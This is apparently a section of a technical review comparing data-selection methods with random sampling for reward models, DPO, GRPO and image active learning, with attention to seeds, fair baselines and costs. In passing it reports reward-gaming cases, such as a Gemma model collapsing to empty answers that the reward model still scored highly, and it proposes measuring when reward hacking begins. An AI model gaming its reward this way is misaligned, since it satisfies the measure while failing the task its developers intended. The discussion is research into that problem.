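In a fair comparison, both methods start from the same model, use the same number of labels and get the same amount of training. If the sampler uses extra examples or computing, the random baseline should get them too. Each method needs more than one run because results vary with the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples.

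*DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing data for reinforcement learning. The selection method that led after three seeds fell below uniform sampling after twelve. For another method, the 95% interval around the measured difference was about ±0.7 points with twelve pairs of runs. With three pairs and the same spread between runs, it would have been ±2.9 points, which is larger than many published gains.

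### Robots and games

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from comparisons of short video clips. They chose the pairs of clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. To test this method, they also trained agents on random pairs, with labels from a program that knew the true reward. Each robot task had five runs with 700 labels, and each game had three runs with 5,500. In some tasks, agents did worse with pairs chosen by disagreement than with random pairs. They called their disagreement score a crude approximation and thought it would be better to choose pairs by the value of information.

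They also tested the timing of the queries. When every query came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learnt to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies became very long. The company's eight rounds of labelling guard against this even if every pair is chosen at random.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reported a better result for selection in teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, with ten runs per method and a simulated labeller. Asking about the most uncertain pairs beat random selection, whether uncertainty was measured by ensemble disagreement or by one model's entropy. Choosing pairs to cover a wide range of behaviour did not beat random selection and was slower. The uncertain pairs included more ties than the random ones, but the robot still learnt more from them.

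These two studies don't fit Hu and colleagues' explanation, from an earlier section, that selecting by disagreement does badly when it picks behaviour the policy no longer shows. Christiano and colleagues drew their pairs from the agent's latest behaviour, and selection sometimes hurt. Lee and colleagues drew theirs from everything the agent had done, and selection helped. The tasks and training algorithms also differed, so these results are only weak evidence against the explanation.

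*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) used human labellers. Each method got 100 comparisons and was run with three seeds. The table gives the average scores, where 100 is expert performance.

| Task | Random | Entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 42.8 | 44.5 | 63.3 |
| Maze | 47.0 | 62.7 | 64.4 |

The maze row may contain a copying error. Its random score and standard deviation match, to two decimal places, those that Yuan and colleagues report elsewhere for a different training algorithm. Its entropy score and standard deviation match one of their main results just as closely. The hopping robot result is therefore better evidence. Choosing by disagreement has a large lead there, but the result comes from one task with three runs per method.

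### Language models

Disagreement has looked less useful for language models. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving found that choosing examples by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. They suspected this was because the reward models all started from the same pre-trained language model and so made similar predictions. The company's five reward models would probably have the same weakness.

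Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested selection in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO gets its reward from the policy itself:

r(answer) = β × log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of it)

It then applies the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section to these rewards. In each round, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, a labeller compares some pairs of them, and the policy trains on the labelled pairs. Oh and colleagues' sampler first selects the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable, then selects the pairs of answers with the largest difference in r. The random baseline gets the same number of labels and the same training.

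The experiments covered 27 combinations of model, dataset and labeller, with three seeds for each. The models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the labellers were reward models or versions of GPT-5. The main measure was the win rate, which is how often the labeller preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the starting model. Random selection had a higher average win rate than the sampler in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 labeller. With the full GPT-5 and the 7-billion-parameter model, random selection reached 54.7%, while the sampler reached 49.0%, which is no better than the starting model.

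However, a model can have a high win rate even when training has seriously damaged it. In one run, Gemma-2B, a small model, wrote shorter and shorter answers until, by step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty. The reward model still scored them higher than the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven general benchmarks.

The sampler looked better than random selection on this measure. When Gemma-2B trained on randomly selected harmlessness data, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with one reward model and 12.4 with another. With the sampler, it fell by less than half a point in both cases. The 9.6-point average could come from one run in three losing about 28 points while the other two hardly changed, so the sampler may have prevented an occasional collapse. But it also caused one in a Llama model on a different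 dataset. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with the sampler. With so few collapses, the difference could easily be chance.

The sampler also took 181 seconds for each cycle of choosing, labelling and updating, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time is hard to justify when a reward model supplies labels at almost no cost.

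### Gains that come with extra data

*CoAct* reports clear gains over random selection in the same kind of training. It trained two models on mathematics and physics problems over four rounds, with 300 labels per round. GPT-5 provided the labels and could see the correct answers. The table gives the final accuracy, in percent, of the weaker model, Llama3-8B. The third column gives results for an earlier rule that picks prompts with unpredictable answers, then picks pairs with nearly equal r.

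| Test | Random | Earlier rule | *CoAct*, selection only | Full *CoAct* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.6 | 39.4 | 36.4 | 43.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| WebInstruct (physics) | 9.6 | 14.9 | 13.5 | 16.0 |

The full method gets more than a choice of labels. It also trains on pairs that the model labelled itself and on new problems that the model wrote. In the first round on GSM8K, Llama3-8B trained on 865 pairs with *CoAct*, compared with 300 for each rival method. *CoAct* also gives a formula for how much the extra pairs are worth. If a share ε of the model's own labels are wrong at random, then

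effective number of labels = bought labels + own labels × (1 − 2ε)²

About 20% of the model's labels disagreed with GPT-5 in that round. With ε at 0.2, the 565 extra pairs are equivalent to about 200 correct ones, so *CoAct* had the equivalent of about 500 labels, compared with 300 for the methods it was tested against. The true equivalent is probably lower because a model's mistakes are not random. A fairer baseline would combine random selection with the same extra data, but *CoAct*'s ablation doesn't include one.

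Without the extra data, *CoAct*'s selection beat random selection by 1.8 points on GSM8K, about one standard error for a test of 1,319 questions, and did slightly worse on MATH. It led by 3.9 points on WebInstruct, but that test has only 156 questions, so the difference is six questions. Part of *CoAct*'s selection is designed to find answers that the model gives consistently but gets wrong. It does this well, since over 80% of the pairs it picked this way in the final round were in the wrong order. But choosing such pairs did little on its own to improve accuracy.

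The earlier rule did better, beating random selection on all three tests with Llama3-8B and on two of three with the stronger model, Qwen3-4B. It prioritizes pairs with nearly equal r, whereas Oh and colleagues' sampler prioritizes pairs with very different r, although both papers trace their rules to the same 2024 method. The difference could matter a great deal, because the policy usually learns more from a near-tie than from a pair it already orders confidently, as long as one answer really is better.

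In *CoAct*, one of the two answers was usually better, because the problems had known solutions. Two chat responses with nearly equal scores may be equally good, so the company shouldn't expect the same gain. The evidence for the rule is also weaker than the table suggests, because *CoAct* averages over three seeds for generating test answers but doesn't describe repeating the training.

### Twelve seeds of reinforcement learning

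Liang and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of chosen and random examples for policies trained on tasks with checkable answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 15,000 problems, split equally among mathematics, logic and science, with five attempts at each problem. They then tested it on 12 benchmarks, weighting the three subjects equally. Training on uniformly sampled problems raised the score by 7.76 points, from 42.0 to 49.8.

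They ran 13 configurations with 12 seeds each. Two were controls, four removed some of the answers from each update, four gave some answers or tokens more weight, and three changed each subject's share during training. The table shows the methods that removed answers or changed subjects' shares.

| Method | What it favours | Difference from control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| difffilter | Problems with two or three right answers out of five | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
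| maxvar | A mix of right and wrong answers to each problem | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
| topk | Answers with the largest advantages, positive or negative | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
| gfpo | Short right answers | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| reward_gap | Subjects with low average reward | +0.45 | −0.09 to 1.00 |
| dump_ucb | Subjects with large advantages or few problems so far | +0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 |
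| tscl | Subjects in which reward is changing fastest | +0.16 | −0.61 to 0.93 |

Every interval includes zero, as do those of the four weighting methods, whose differences ranged from −0.86 to −0.02. The intervals still allow for a modest benefit. Changing the subject shares looks the most promising, since all three estimates are positive and one interval barely reaches zero, but all three gains are smaller than the gap between the two controls. Both controls drew equally from the three subjects, yet the control for these three methods scored 49.0 and the other scored 49.8.

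The results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B. Uniform sampling raised its score from 10.9 to 21.1, the other methods ended between 18.7 and 22.0, and no method was consistently best across the two models. Liang and colleagues redid this evaluation because an earlier version silently scored some mathematics tasks as zero.

The choice of benchmarks also changed which method appeared best. Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations of an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. On a summary of five mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, topk and a weighting method called diffband led, but gfpo and difffilter led on the full set of 12. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.33, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

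The main reason is that the shorter list contains no logic, although a third of the training problems were logic puzzles. Diffband had the highest logic score of the nine and the lowest science score, so its rank depends heavily on which subjects are included. Changing the weights while keeping all 12 benchmarks mattered much less, with correlations of 0.88. The nine configurations differed by only 0.9 points on the shorter list, with three seeds each, so much of that ranking is probably noise, and the negative correlation does not show that methods good at mathematics are bad overall. If a paper reports only mathematics benchmarks, its best method could easily differ from the best method on a broader test.

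These experiments also don't test one of the main advantages a sampler could have, which is saving computation by predicting which problems will be useful and skipping those that are too easy or too hard. The methods that removed or reweighted answers acted after the policy had made its five attempts, too late to save that computation. Only the three subject-share methods acted before the attempts, and they could choose a subject but not a problem.

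### Images and stronger baselines

In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2022), Munjal and colleagues retested several methods for choosing images, including VAAL from an earlier section, under identical training conditions. The gains over random selection were inconsistent. With strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely, the methods had little or no advantage. Some earlier gains may therefore have come from comparing a new method with a poorly trained baseline.

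Better training doesn't always remove the advantage of chosen examples. In *Effective Evaluation of Deep Active Learning on Image Classification Tasks* (2021), Beck and colleagues also reimplemented several methods in a common framework. When training included randomly altered copies of the images, active learning needed a quarter to half as many labels as random selection. However, a more elaborate method no longer consistently beat plain uncertainty sampling. Both studies show that the training recipe can matter as much as the selection rule, so the company should settle its recipe before comparing samplers.

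### Questions written to fool a model

People can also act as the sampler by writing questions that a model gets wrong. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned workers to write either questions that fooled a model or ordinary questions. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer to fool a model may write different questions anyway.

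Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a range of ordinary datasets from other sources. A likely reason is that workers who find a trick reuse it, as happened in Redwood's injury project, so the training data contains many examples of a few weaknesses and fewer of everything else.

Repeating the process can give a better result. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace and colleagues (2022) ran 20 rounds in which workers tried to fool updated models. The models had to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test set than models trained on ordinary examples. The adversarial examples were also more varied in wording and had fewer patterns that gave away the answer.

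In earlier studies, workers attacked models for one to three rounds. Over 20 rounds, workers have to find new tricks as the model learns the old ones. But Wallace and colleagues used a small set of paragraphs, which 20 rounds could cover thoroughly. The company's customers can ask about anything, so a few rounds of attacks would miss most subjects.

### Where selection has the most to gain

A sampler has the most room to help on rare cases. If 1% of the company's prompts concern medication doses, 1,000 random comparisons will include about 10 of them, while a sampler that favours them tenfold will find about 100. But even if the reward model's accuracy on those prompts rose from 60% to 90%, its overall accuracy would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. Reliably detecting such a small gain would take about 120 pairs of runs if results varied between runs as much as Liang and colleagues found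 for difffilter. The negative results on average scores are therefore weak evidence about rare cases, which the company should test separately.

Selection can also help when the learner will be used on inputs that differ from those in its pool. ReQueST and EPIG, described earlier, both did well in such tests, but each had information about the inputs that mattered. ReQueST had a model of the environment, and EPIG had a set of target inputs. Random selection should have the same information where possible. For example, if the company knows that its assistant will soon serve hospitals, it could draw random pairs from medical prompts, and a sampler would have to do better than those pairs.

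Whether a small advantage is worth having depends on the price of labels. Suppose a human comparison costs $1 and an hour on a graphics processor costs $4. The extra 172 seconds that Oh and colleagues' sampler takes per cycle would then cost about 19 cents, so it would pay for itself by saving one comparison per cycle. It would be a poor investment if a program supplied the labels, but a far better one for the robot scientist in the first section, which needed a laboratory experiment for each label.

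*CoAct* suggests that selection matters more for weak starting models, but the evidence is mixed. On GSM8K, the best and worst methods it tested finished 9.0 points apart with Llama3-8B, which started at 24%, and 1.3 points apart with Qwen3-4B, which started at 88%. But Qwen3-4B ended near 94%, which left little room for methods to differ. On the physics problems, where both models had room to improve, the earlier rule's lead over random selection was larger for the stronger model.

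In Liang and colleagues' results, Difffilter compared better with uniform sampling when the model was larger. It did 0.8 points worse with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, about the same with 7 billion, and 1.2 points better with 14 billion. The filter keeps problems that the model solves two or three times out of five. A weak model has few of these, so it may be left with too little to learn from. All but the 7-billion result come from three seeds, so the trend may be due to chance.

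### Trained samplers

Apart from the human attackers, nearly all these comparisons test fixed rules, such as choosing examples by disagreement, entropy or solve rate. A trained sampler might succeed where these rules failed, because it could learn that such a score is misleading. Their failures still show that it should be tested against a strong random baseline, since a sampler that beats a bad rule may do worse than random selection.

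The few direct tests of trained samplers are encouraging but small. Actor-Curator beat uniform sampling on most of its benchmarks, and CompassPlay beat a proposer with a fixed difficulty reward, but both tests used fewer than 12 seeds. Neither used human preferences, so we don't yet know whether a trained sampler would choose better pairs for a reward model than random selection. Adversarial samplers such as Adv-RM's attacker haven't been tested this way either. The most useful test would compare the pairs the attacker finds with an equal number of new random pairs, all labelled by people, and measure how long a policy can train before reward hacking begins.

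Such tests need more runs than most papers report. With the variation that Liang and colleagues found for difffilter, detecting a one-point gain four times out of five takes about 13 pairs of runs, and detecting a half-point gain takes about 45. The random baseline should also get extra data and compute equal to what was used to train the sampler. For example, if training the sampler took 200 human comparisons and 100 GPU-hours, the baseline should get 200 more comparisons and 100 more GPU-hours of training.
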